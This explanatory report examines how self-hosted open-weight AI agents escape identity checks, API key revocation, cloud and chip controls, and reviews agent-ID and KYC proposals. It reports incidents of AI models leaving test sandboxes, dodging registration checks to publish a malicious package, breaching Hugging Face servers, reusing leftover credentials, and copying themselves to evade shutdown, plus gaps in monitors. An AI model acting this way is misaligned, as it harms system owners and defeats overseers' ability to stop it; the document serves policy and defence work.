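# Self-hosted open-weight AI agents and the limits of identity-based containment

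## What an agent runs on and who can switch it off

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back so that the model can produce the next step. Many agents reach their model over the internet, through a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Others use an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download and run. An agent is self-hosted when its model runs on hardware that its operator or the agent itself controls, with no model provider in between.

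Self-hosting matters because much of the practical control over AI depends on accounts. A company that provides a model knows roughly who its customers are, and it can refuse further service to a customer whose agent starts breaking into computers. Identity-based containment means stopping an agent by refusing, revoking or tracing the credentials it needs to use a service. A self-hosted agent needs no credentials to use its own model, so no model provider can cut it off. Whether other companies can still refuse it service depends on what the agent runs on and what it still has to get from other people.

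### The parts of an agent

The weights are the largest part of an agent, and they do nothing until somebody runs the model. A model of 500 billion numbers, at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, about the capacity of a good laptop's disk. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Processors load the weights into memory and compute the output a word or part of a word at a time. For a large model, this takes expensive processors, a lot of memory and steady power.

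The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It is light enough to run on an old laptop or the cheapest rented server. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give the agent access to other people's services, such as an email account, a cloud account or a wallet. Hardware is whatever all this runs on, and an agent may well use a small machine for the harness and somebody else's large machines for inference.

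A language model ordinarily keeps no record between calls, so the harness stores the task's history and sends it with each call. A working agent therefore depends on a constant exchange between the harness and the model, and it stops if either becomes unavailable.

### What happens when a provider revokes a key

A program uses a provider's model through an API, an interface built for software. Each request includes a key, a long secret string that identifies a customer's account. The provider's server looks up the key and passes the text to the model only if the account is in good standing. The harness then carries out any action in the reply and sends the next request with a slightly longer history.

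The provider revokes the key by changing an entry in its own records. The agent's next request then fails the key check, and the server returns an error instead of a reply, so the harness has no further action to carry out. The agent's files remain on the operator's disk, but no model is processing them. Every other copy of the agent that shares the key also stops, whatever country it runs in.

A provider's power to cut off an agent is strong but has obvious gaps. The provider must first pick out the agent from the many legitimate programs that also make calls all day with no human present. An operator with a second account, or an account at another company, can point the harness there instead, although the company that provides that account can also cut the agent off.

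On a self-hosted machine, the harness sends much the same request to a program running locally. There is no account to look up, or only one that the operator created. The developer who published the weights takes no part in the exchange and receives no sign of it. The developer can take down the download page, forbid the use in a licence or publish a safer version, but none of these steps changes copies already downloaded. Anyone who wants to stop the agent has to get at the machine, its power, its network connection or something the agent needs from outside.

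### Four hosting cases and five containment layers

Who can get at the machine depends on where the model runs, and four cases cover most of the ground.

- **A provider's API.** The provider runs inference and can end it.
- **Rented hardware.** The operator, or the agent, leases machines from a cloud company and loads the weights onto them. The cloud company may have no idea what is running, but it can suspend the account and switch off the machines.
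- **Operator-owned hardware.** No company has a comparable switch. The operator can pull the plug, and an outsider needs the help of the internet provider, the power company or the police.
- **Compromised hardware.** The agent runs on a machine that it or its operator has broken into. The rightful owner can wipe the machine and has every reason to do so, once the owner finds out.

A containment layer is a place where someone other than the operator can stop or limit an agent. At the identity layer, services refuse or revoke credentials. At the compute layer, chip makers and cloud companies restrict who gets powerful processors and for what. At the host and network layer, the owners of machines and networks keep intruders out, find those that get in and cut their traffic. At the payment layer, banks, card companies and currency exchanges refuse or freeze the money an agent needs. At the release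 layer, a developer can withhold a model's weights, but this works only before they are published.

### Where an identity check can stop an agent

"Identity" covers more than the key to a model. A check can come at the model call, at the compute account, at the payment, or at the service or system the agent is trying to use. Self-hosting necessarily removes only the check at the model call. The rest depend on the hosting case:

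| Hosting case | Model call | Compute account | Payment | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API | Yes | Only for the small machine under the harness | Yes, for use of the model | Yes |
| Rented hardware | No | Yes | Yes, for the rent | Yes |
| Operator-owned hardware | No | No | Only if the agent buys something | Yes |
| Compromised hardware | No | Only the victim's own account | Only if the agent buys something | Yes |

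"Yes" here means only that somebody is in a position to check. They may not do so, and the check may be poor. Anthropic reviewed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had left the test environment open to the internet. One case illustrates how such checks work in practice. The model, Claude Mythos 5, set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. To register, it needed an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, but failed to pay. It then found an email provider with looser requirements, registered, and published the package, which 15 systems installed.

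Mythos 5 was not self-hosted, but the phone number and payment requirements would have obstructed a self-hosted agent just as much. They stopped the model until it found a service that required less. Checks at outside services are only as strong as those of the least strict service an agent can use for its task, which is one reason some writers want every agent to carry an identifier that all services recognise.

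Some commercial products already control an agent's access without changing the model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its task. An administrator can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. In principle this would also work on a self-hosted agent, but only if a company has installed the product and the agent's credentials pass through it.

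### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In the best-documented case of agents acting outside their bounds, the developer could still switch them off. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way onto the internet, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were mostly looking for answers to their test. In an independent review, the research groups METR and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, according to a summary in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan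 House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

The agents ran ordinary software on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, but their weights never left OpenAI's infrastructure. The newsletter Hyperdimensional treats this as the central point about the episode, because somebody could, as a last resort, have found the machines that held the weights and cut the power. The agents did not try to copy their weights or find other hardware. In the newsletter's terms, they were rogue but not sovereign. A self-sovereign agent pays for its own running and can move between hosts.

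OpenAI could switch off its agents but did not do so promptly, according to the dates in its technical report. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run need not stop. On July 5, after an outage, the company took a compromised internal server offline. It rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. Another alert came on July 19, and OpenAI began stopping the runs. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with the model family and locked away the weights. On July 25 it ended all training and inference on the model chiefly responsible and on its derivatives, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family.

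Even inside a single company with full authority over its own machines, eleven days passed between the renewed internet access and the first stop, and it took ten more to find the last running version. Stopping one model also doesn't disable the credentials it has already left behind. On July 19, agents built on a different internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

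Still, the steps of July 23 and 25 ended the problem for that model. Nobody could have taken either step if the same agents had been self-hosted, running from downloaded weights on servers rented from half a dozen companies. Each company could have closed the accounts involved on its own service, but only after identifying them.

### Automated shutdown, and where it ends

OpenAI has since tried to make shutdown faster. During tool-using training and tests of its stronger models, monitors now read the model's written reasoning and page staff when something looks dangerous. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The technical report also describes two tools still in development. One would halt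 tests across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task, and the other would end a test automatically if the people on call do not answer. The stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In September the company told two members of Congress that its engineers were building "automated shutdown capabilities", according to the Reuters report *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems* in The Indian Express.

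A provider can also withdraw a model before it causes serious harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions, then restored limited access with new monitoring.

An automatic off switch can respond only to attacks that its monitoring detects. Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and Axios reports that half of the attacks were never detected and only eight were detected every time.

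For self-hosted agents, though, the detector's accuracy doesn't matter, because whoever runs inference controls the whole monitoring system. OpenAI's newer monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and only the party whose processors run the model can install them. Much of a commercial model's good behaviour also comes from outside the weights. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's production harness and standing instructions. Someone who downloads the weights of a model gets none of that unless they rebuild it.

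Legislation has so far taken the same approach. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI firms to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Such an order could stop a model that only the firm operates, but if the firm has published the weights, it could comply fully and other people's copies would keep running.

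### Copying the files or copying the model

An agent can copy itself in two ways, which call for different responses. A weight-based replicator carries or downloads its own weights and runs them on each new host. An API-based replicator copies only its prompts and harness and keeps calling a provider's model.

The API-based kind is far easier to build. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular early in 2026, stores an agent's instructions, persona and notes in about 50 kilobytes of text, and anyone can download the rest. A terabyte of weights is twenty million times larger. Over a home connection that uploads ten megabits a second, sending the text takes a fraction of a second, while sending the weights takes more than nine days. Agents that spread by copying these files are called "personality self-replicators", since the personality is all they need to copy. They can also edit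 the files, so copies come to differ and the ones that spread best become more common.

The comparison of file sizes slightly overstates the disadvantage of weight-based replicators. An agent on an open-weight model does not need to upload anything, because the new host can download the weights from a public site over a fast connection. But it still needs a machine that can run them, and such machines are scarcer and more expensive than the cheap or free servers that can run a harness.

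An API-based replicator, by contrast, depends at every step on a company that can cut it off. The model's developer has usually trained it to refuse criminal work, whereas someone who holds open weights can remove those refusals by retraining the model. Providers have trouble telling a replicator from ordinary automation, which also opens accounts and provisions servers. But only a handful of companies offer the most capable models, and each sees all the traffic to its own models.

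An agent can move from one kind to the other. The 50 kilobytes of text work with almost any model, so an agent that loses its key can carry on with an open-weight model, presumably a less capable one, if it has one within reach. Early in 2026, one could reasonably argue that only the best closed models could sustain an agent over a long task, and that the few companies selling them therefore had an effective veto. That argument holds as long as open-weight models stay well behind.

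### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, and the gap depends on the measure used. The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and find how much earlier a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, released the weights in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

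Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of about three months in October 2025, according to its *Open-weight models*. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, which corresponds to a difference in score similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer in computer security, the skill that matters most for an agent trying to take over other machines. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. On narrow security tasks GLM-5.2, released in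 June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer exercises it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The veto argument therefore still had some force for long tasks, but little for short ones.

The smaller figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so a private test is probably a better guide to how a model will perform on an unfamiliar network.

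If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind closed models on security, then in January or February 2027 they will match the closed models that were on sale in July 2026. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never released, so an open-weight equivalent may take longer. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities "soon". Less capable models can already do real damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

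## The case for identity checks

A self-hosted agent can compute without anyone's permission, but it can do little else alone. It needs customers to earn money, and suppliers to have anything built, shipped or synthesised. These customers and suppliers can check who they are dealing with, and the check doesn't require finding the machine that runs the model or getting help from the company that trained it.

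Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the strongest legal case for this view in *How to Count AIs*. They compare a stored copy of a model's stolen weights to DNA in a test tube, because it is no threat until somebody pays to run it. They propose a public register of companies that AI agents run and humans own. A seller of computing power would get an enforceable contract and somebody to sue when dealing with a registered company, but not when dealing with an unregistered copy. The unregistered copy would be "effectively unbanked", and many sellers would have reason to turn it away even if no law required them to.

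The argument for identity checks is strongest for self-sovereign agents, the subject of Qu, Zhao and colleagues' *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026). Such an agent must repeatedly do business with strangers to pay its bills, and any of them can refuse. An agent whose operator supplies the hardware and electricity needs far fewer of these transactions, and one running on hacked machines may need none.

### How an agent ID would work

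*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of IDs for agent instances. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools, memory and history. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently, so a service that wants to stop one needs a way to tell it from the rest. An agent ID uniquely identifies an instance and uses cryptography to prevent another program from claiming it. The ID can also link the instance to a person or company, which the paper calls identity binding, and it can carry certificates. A certificate is a claim by a developer, user or auditor about the agent, such as which tools it can reach or how closely a human supervises it.

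In the version Arbel and colleagues propose, the agent signs its request with a secret key. The bank or shop looks up the matching public key in the register and uses it to check the signature, which should take a fraction of a second. It can then see what the agent is authorized to do, such as commit its company to no more than $10,000, and refuse anything beyond that. Browsers already do much the same when they check that a website is genuine. The register can withhold the owner's name from the shop and disclose it only when investigators require it, much as a bank knows who holds a card but the merchant may not.

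The two most important uses of IDs for containment are incident response and action against a particular agent. An agent might split a harmful job among several sub-agents, or cheat a dozen companies once each, so that no single company sees the pattern. A shared identifier would let investigators connect these actions. Existing identifiers do this poorly because a login token identifies an agent only to the service that issued it, and an internet address can change or serve many users at once. IDs would also let services slow or stop one agent without restricting everyone else who uses its model, just as an operating system numbers its running programs so that an administrator can slow or stop one of them.

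Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no intermediary can monitor an agent running on local hardware. They suggest that the people and agents who deal with it could report what it does, but they doubt that a report about an anonymous agent would give investigators much to go on. They concede other limits as well:

- An ID helps only if other parties recognise it, and competing systems may refuse each other's IDs.
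- A service that also handles ordinary software cannot easily demand an ID from every program that connects.
- Attackers can steal IDs, or use leaked records of an agent's activity to pick out valuable targets.
- A certificate is worth no more than the certifier's work. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks at all, and one study found its certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

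### Ball's proposal for agents with no owner

Linking an agent's ID to a person doesn't help when no person is behind the agent. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, addressed that case in September 2026. He wants every agent to have a persistent identifier, like the Social Security number that Americans receive as children and keep for life. An agent acting for someone would be linked to that person, and everyone in a transaction could see whose agent it was. The person would be responsible for negligent or malicious use.

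An agent with no owner would get its own identifier and a separate status. It could trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, it would be blacklisted from the legitimate economy and its assets would be frozen. Ball would also restrict what even law-abiding ownerless agents could do in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating construction equipment. An agent able to drive a bulldozer would be permitted to do so only if a human were responsible for it.

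Ball thinks ownerless agents are inevitable and that a total ban on them would backfire. Banned agents would have no access to lawful work and would have to support themselves by crime. They would also lack legal status, which gives an agent something to lose by breaking the law. Ball compares the result to the War on Drugs, which made many of the harms of the drug trade worse.

An agent has less to lose by breaking the law when legal work pays poorly. Ball expects competition to push agents' pay for online gig work down to barely enough to keep them running, and expects crime to pay better, at least sometimes. Arbel and colleagues take a stricter position than Ball and argue that every registered company must have an identifiable human owner. If registration were compulsory, an agent without an owner would have almost no lawful way to do business, which is close to the ban that Ball warns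 against.

Ball also leaves open what the identifier should attach to. If it attached to a model family, all ownerless copies of a model would be blacklisted once enough copies of it had committed crimes. Ball thinks this might give the agents that do AI research a reason to align their successors well. But collective punishment suits open-weight models badly, because anyone can alter the weights and rename the result, and an agent on its own hardware can report any model name. Copying would undermine an identifier for each instance. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that one agent can run as hundreds of instances that all present the same credential.

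### A worked case: one blacklisted agent

Suppose a programmer installs an open-weight model on a home server, registers the agent and tells it to earn enough to cover its own costs. The agent takes coding jobs on a freelance platform, splits its earnings between a payment account and cryptocurrency, and rents a second server from a cloud company. In its third month, it copies a client's customer records and sells them. The client reports the theft, and the register's operator revokes the agent's ID. Suppose also that every bank, cloud company and large platform in the country checks the register, though no country has anything close to this today.

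| Activity | After the ID is invalid |
|---|---|
| Taking jobs on the freelance platform | Lost |
| Spending from the payment account | Lost, because the company freezes it |
| Holding cryptocurrency under its own keys | Kept, though exchanges may refuse to convert it |
| Running on the rented server | Lost once the cloud company acts |
| Ordering goods, laboratory work or machinery | Lost with every supplier that checks |
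| Running and planning on the home server | Kept while the programmer leaves it on |
| Copying itself to another machine | Kept wherever it has access or can get it |
| Using email, forums and sites that do not check | Kept |
| Attacking poorly secured machines | Kept |

The agent loses its income, part of its savings and half its hardware. If it had rented both servers, it might have stopped altogether. The ID also leads to the programmer, who can shut down the home server. Finding the owner is probably the most important use of an ID against a self-hosted agent, but it works only when the owner is real, reachable, and either willing to act or within reach of the police.

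The outcome is different if the agent copies itself to a stranger's poorly secured machine before the client complains. The revocation still ends its lawful income, but the copy keeps running, and its location is unknown to the programmer and missing from the register. Most of the agent's remaining options are unlawful. For this one agent, the blacklist has the effect that Ball fears from a general ban, although by then the agent has given good cause for being blacklisted.

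Freezing assets has a similar gap. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) describe agents on decentralised networks that hold their own cryptographic keys, so nobody else can override an agent's control of its resources.

### Can anyone make agents take part?

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) state the most basic objection in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer, and nobody on the open internet can force them to carry an ID.

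The law can regulate the businesses an agent deals with instead of the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues would require businesses to check an agent's credentials, and might make those that fail to check share liability for the harm. They don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and an unsophisticated victim may accept forged credentials. Some buyers and platforms would rather not know who they are dealing with, either because the trade is illegal or because checking would drive customers away. A legal duty should change the behaviour of ordinary businesses that avoid checks to keep customers, but it will do little about criminal markets or companies in countries that have not adopted the rule.

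A business also has to know that its customer is an agent. Agents often act indistinguishably from the users they represent, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login. An agent that uses an ordinary web page faces only the checks that people face, and those have become weaker. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* reports that language models can solve many of the puzzles meant to keep out bots and can produce photorealistic identity documents. A rule that agents must identify themselves will therefore mainly catch those that comply voluntarily, unless people also have to prove that they are people. Ball accepts this and says that human users would need unique identifiers too.

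Enforcement therefore directly reduces anonymity, and Chan and colleagues warn that this loss can endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. Ball would allow anonymity for some services but not others. People could still post anonymously on social media, but nobody could anonymously order synthetic DNA or rent large amounts of computing power, for which cloud companies would check their customers. A social network could ask for proof that a real person opened an account without learning which person.

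This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, but it has drawbacks. An agent can pass as a person wherever people may stay anonymous without such a proof, and if a service does require one, somebody can lend or sell theirs. An agent with no valid ID would therefore keep much of its ability to post, persuade and defraud. Privacy is also a problem, even when the proof conceals a name. Otsuka and colleagues note that records of when each check took place and who asked for it can together reveal in detail what an organisation's agents do. Such records would presumably reveal what people do as well.

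Strict checks can also drive away harmless users. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when companies block agents that lack approved credentials, employees with legitimate work move their agents to channels that nobody logs. Ball's argument against a ban therefore applies to the ID requirement too. Hobbyists and small open-source projects would be among the first to drop out, since they have no staff to manage credentials, and they are also the most likely to self-host for innocent reasons. Otsuka and colleagues suggest research into systems that demand strong credentials only for high-risk decisions. Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version of their rule that would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

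### Who issues an ID, and who hears that it is void?

The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They observe that nobody has the funding or standing to build an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free automated service that helped make encrypted web connections nearly universal. An equivalent for agents would also have a harder job, because software can confirm that an applicant controls a web address, as Let's Encrypt does, but can't test who will answer for an agent's conduct.

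Existing institutions could fill some of the gap. American states already register companies, and Arbel and colleagues note that Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by software. Payment companies have also started to identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. A self-hosted agent could in principle get an ID through its owner's bank, with no model provider involved.

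Ownerless agents are harder to register, because nothing shows that two of them are different. For agents with owners, Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one root credential, so that a thousand agents acting as a crowd would all trace back to the same person. The problem already exists on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An ownerless agent can't be traced to a person, so unless registration is expensive, it can sign up again each time it is blacklisted. Ball's comparison with the Social Security number doesn't hold for these agents because, unlike a child, an agent can be copied any number of times.

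Revocation is a separate problem, because a valid signature shows only that the issuer once approved the agent. To find out whether the approval still stands, a shop has to ask the issuer or keep an up-to-date list. Reid and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to announce that a credential is void without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it. The usual workaround is to make credentials expire quickly. If they last a day, a blacklisted agent can keep trading for up to a day. Shorter lifetimes narrow that window but require constant renewal, which suits long-running agents poorly.

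If a shop consulted a central register at every transaction, a revocation would take effect there at the next lookup. But the register would also put a record of everyone's dealings in one place, and an outage could halt them all. Alternatively, the issuer could send out notices, as in the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol that Otsuka and colleagues describe, which alerts subscribed services as soon as the issuer withdraws access. Large regulated companies could probably make either method work, but a service that uses neither will go on accepting the revoked credential.

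The remaining objection is that credentials can be stolen, and it too has only a partial answer. Engineers can bind a token to a secret key and require a fresh signature with each request, so that a token copied from a log is useless by itself. But an intruder who controls the machine that holds the key can still sign requests. Hidden instructions in a web page or document can also redirect an agent without any theft, while its credentials remain valid. A blacklist would then stop the victim's agent, but the attacker could redirect another.

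### The agent's credentials and its targets' credentials

Much of the pessimism about identity checks on self-hosted agents applies only to the credentials issued to the agent itself, such as its ID, accounts and payment tokens. An agent that attacks other systems also uses the passwords, keys and tokens of the people and programs that legitimately use those systems.

Disabling an agent's ID requires its issuer to revoke it and many separate services to recognize the revocation, whereas a system's owner can cancel a stolen password alone. The owner doesn't need to know who the intruder is, which model it uses or where that model runs. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a stolen work laptop, where the IT department revokes that employee's access token and everyone else carries on working. At OpenAI in July 2026, cancelling the keys that earlier agents had left behind would have prevented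 any later agent, self-hosted or not, from using them.

Identity checks can limit how an agent spreads. An agent on one machine can search it for stored keys to other machines, log in to one of them, install a copy and repeat the process from there. If the owner has cancelled the keys, the login fails. The first copy keeps running, but it can't use those keys to reach the next machine. More generally, Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the harm a compromised agent can do depends on the authority and credentials within its reach.

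Many organisations are poorly prepared to revoke one program's access without affecting others. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 percent treated their agents as separate identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared keys. An owner who discovers that a thief has a shared key must either leave it valid or cut off every program that uses it. Owners also have many credentials to track, as another analysis found 144 non-human identities for every human one in company systems. Separate, short-lived keys with narrow permissions would let an owner cancel one quickly and disrupt little else.

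Even then, the owner has to discover the theft, and an intruder with administrator rights may already have created new credentials. Some break-ins need no credential. A worm driven by a language model has spread between laboratory machines by planning its own exploits, and an owner has to fix the software or isolate the machine to stop that kind of attack.

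## The case for control over chips and cloud accounts

Every self-hosted agent needs a processor, even a worm that needs no password. Large models run on costly chips that come from a few dozen advanced factories and mostly end up in data centres, which are hard to hide. Some therefore argue that controls should apply to the chips and the companies that rent them out.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats computing hardware as the main point at which governments could intervene. They could limit who gets large numbers of advanced chips, monitor what the chips do, or switch them off. Much of this thinking is about training, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. A downloaded model has already been trained, so only limits on inference would stop an agent that uses it, and inference takes far less hardware.

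Barnett and his co-authors grade each measure by how ready the technology is. Controls at the data centre, such as kill switches, get the top grade, meaning no technical hurdle remains. Controls built into the chips get the lowest grade, meaning there is no working prototype. Rented and owned hardware differ in a similar way, because only a rented machine already has someone other than its user who can shut it off.

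### What a cloud company can see and stop

A cloud company has its best chance to identify a customer when the customer opens an account. It may ask for only an email address and a payment card, or it may ask for registration papers and trace who ultimately owns the business. Rules that require a company to identify its customers are called "know your customer" (KYC) rules. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate thorough checks on chip buyers as an established method of medium effectiveness. Software that reads corporate filings can find a hidden owner, but the check happens before the sale and doesn't show what the buyer does later. Checks on cloud customers have the same limit.

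Once the machine is running, the cloud company knows how many processors the customer rents, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. Monitoring software can add to this. Nvidia, which makes most advanced AI chips, offers a program that records processor use, memory traffic, power draw and the links between machines, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. With such readings, the company may be able to tell a training run from inference, but it can't tell an agent planning a break-in from one answering customers' emails. To do that, it would have to read the customer's data, which cloud companies generally promise not to do.

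The first warning will therefore often come from outside the company, such as a complaint about an attack from one of its addresses, a bank reversing a charge on a stolen card, or a call from the police. The company can then stop the virtual machine, cut its network connection and lock the account within minutes, without the customer's help. The agent stops mid-task, and its files stay on the company's disks, where investigators can examine them.

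For a cloud company, deciding to suspend a machine is harder than suspending it. Suspending the wrong one may take down a hospital's booking system, so the company will usually want more evidence than a suspicious graph. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a monitor had flagged its network traffic, even though they could see far more of what their agents were doing than a cloud company can see of what its customers are doing.

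Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could examine how much computing capacity each cloud company provides to each customer. They expect this to be moderately effective, though nobody yet does it to enforce export rules. They expect comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business to be less effective. Either method might expose a furniture importer that rents a thousand chips. But an agent may need only one server, and a small software firm that rents one would look normal.

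### The rules on cloud customers

The United States has had a draft rule on identifying cloud customers since January 2024. The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American sellers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processors, storage and networks, verify the identity of foreign customers. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) adds that sellers would have to identify the real owner of every account, including American ones, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The government could also restrict or forbid accounts for foreigners it had reasonable grounds to suspect of cyberattacks. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no further step after the consultation closed in April 2024.

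The draft would also require cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Someone who runs a downloaded model does little or no training, so this requirement would probably miss most self-hosted agents. The identity checks would be more useful because they would give investigators a name to start from.

A newer rule goes further but has a narrower target. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows a foreign data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must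 ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include such companies and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A server with eight H100s has about one percent of that capacity. The rule does not cover operators in France or Ohio, however much computing power they use.

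The rule may also be on weak legal ground. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and it had backed a bill to give itself the missing authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it had not become law when the rule came out.

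Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company that wants a licence to export certain chips to China must show that the buyer will run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help locate the chips but wouldn't identify the people renting them.

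These rules mostly govern which countries' companies can get large amounts of computing power. To contain an agent, somebody has to know who is renting one ordinary server and be willing to switch it off the same day. An agent or its operator can shop around and needs only one seller that asks few questions, just as Claude Mythos 5 needed only one email provider with loose requirements.

Resellers make it even harder to identify customers. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the draft rule ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. The company that owns a machine may know only the reseller, and the reseller may know only another reseller. The owner can still shut the machine down, but may not learn whose agent was running on it or where else that customer rents machines.

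Lax sellers have to buy chips too, which gives their suppliers leverage over them. The November rule uses that leverage on data centres, and Nvidia has begun to do something similar. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company will require non-American "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its location software. A supplier could in principle also require checks on small customers and a quick response to complaints. This would work on sellers that need new chips, but much less well on those that can manage with the chips they have.

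### Locating a chip that somebody owns

Operator-owned hardware has no landlord, so an outsider who wants to stop it must first find it. The leading proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, because no signal can travel faster than light. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals reach poorly into data centres, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours the timing method, which works as follows:

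1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered.
4. The landmark halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip can be.
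5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. Light in a vacuum travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the landmark. Light travels about two thirds as fast in optical fibre, so if the signal went through fibre, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

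The vacuum limit is safer because nobody can beat it, whereas an operator with a fast radio link could beat the fibre limit. But it also makes the circles larger. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres, though the cities are 7,500 kilometres apart. A chip 400 kilometres from a landmark may well take 10 milliseconds to answer, and the resulting circle can include a forbidden country next door. In modest tests, IAPS found that under the vacuum limit, chips that are where their operators say they are might fail to prove it more than half the time.

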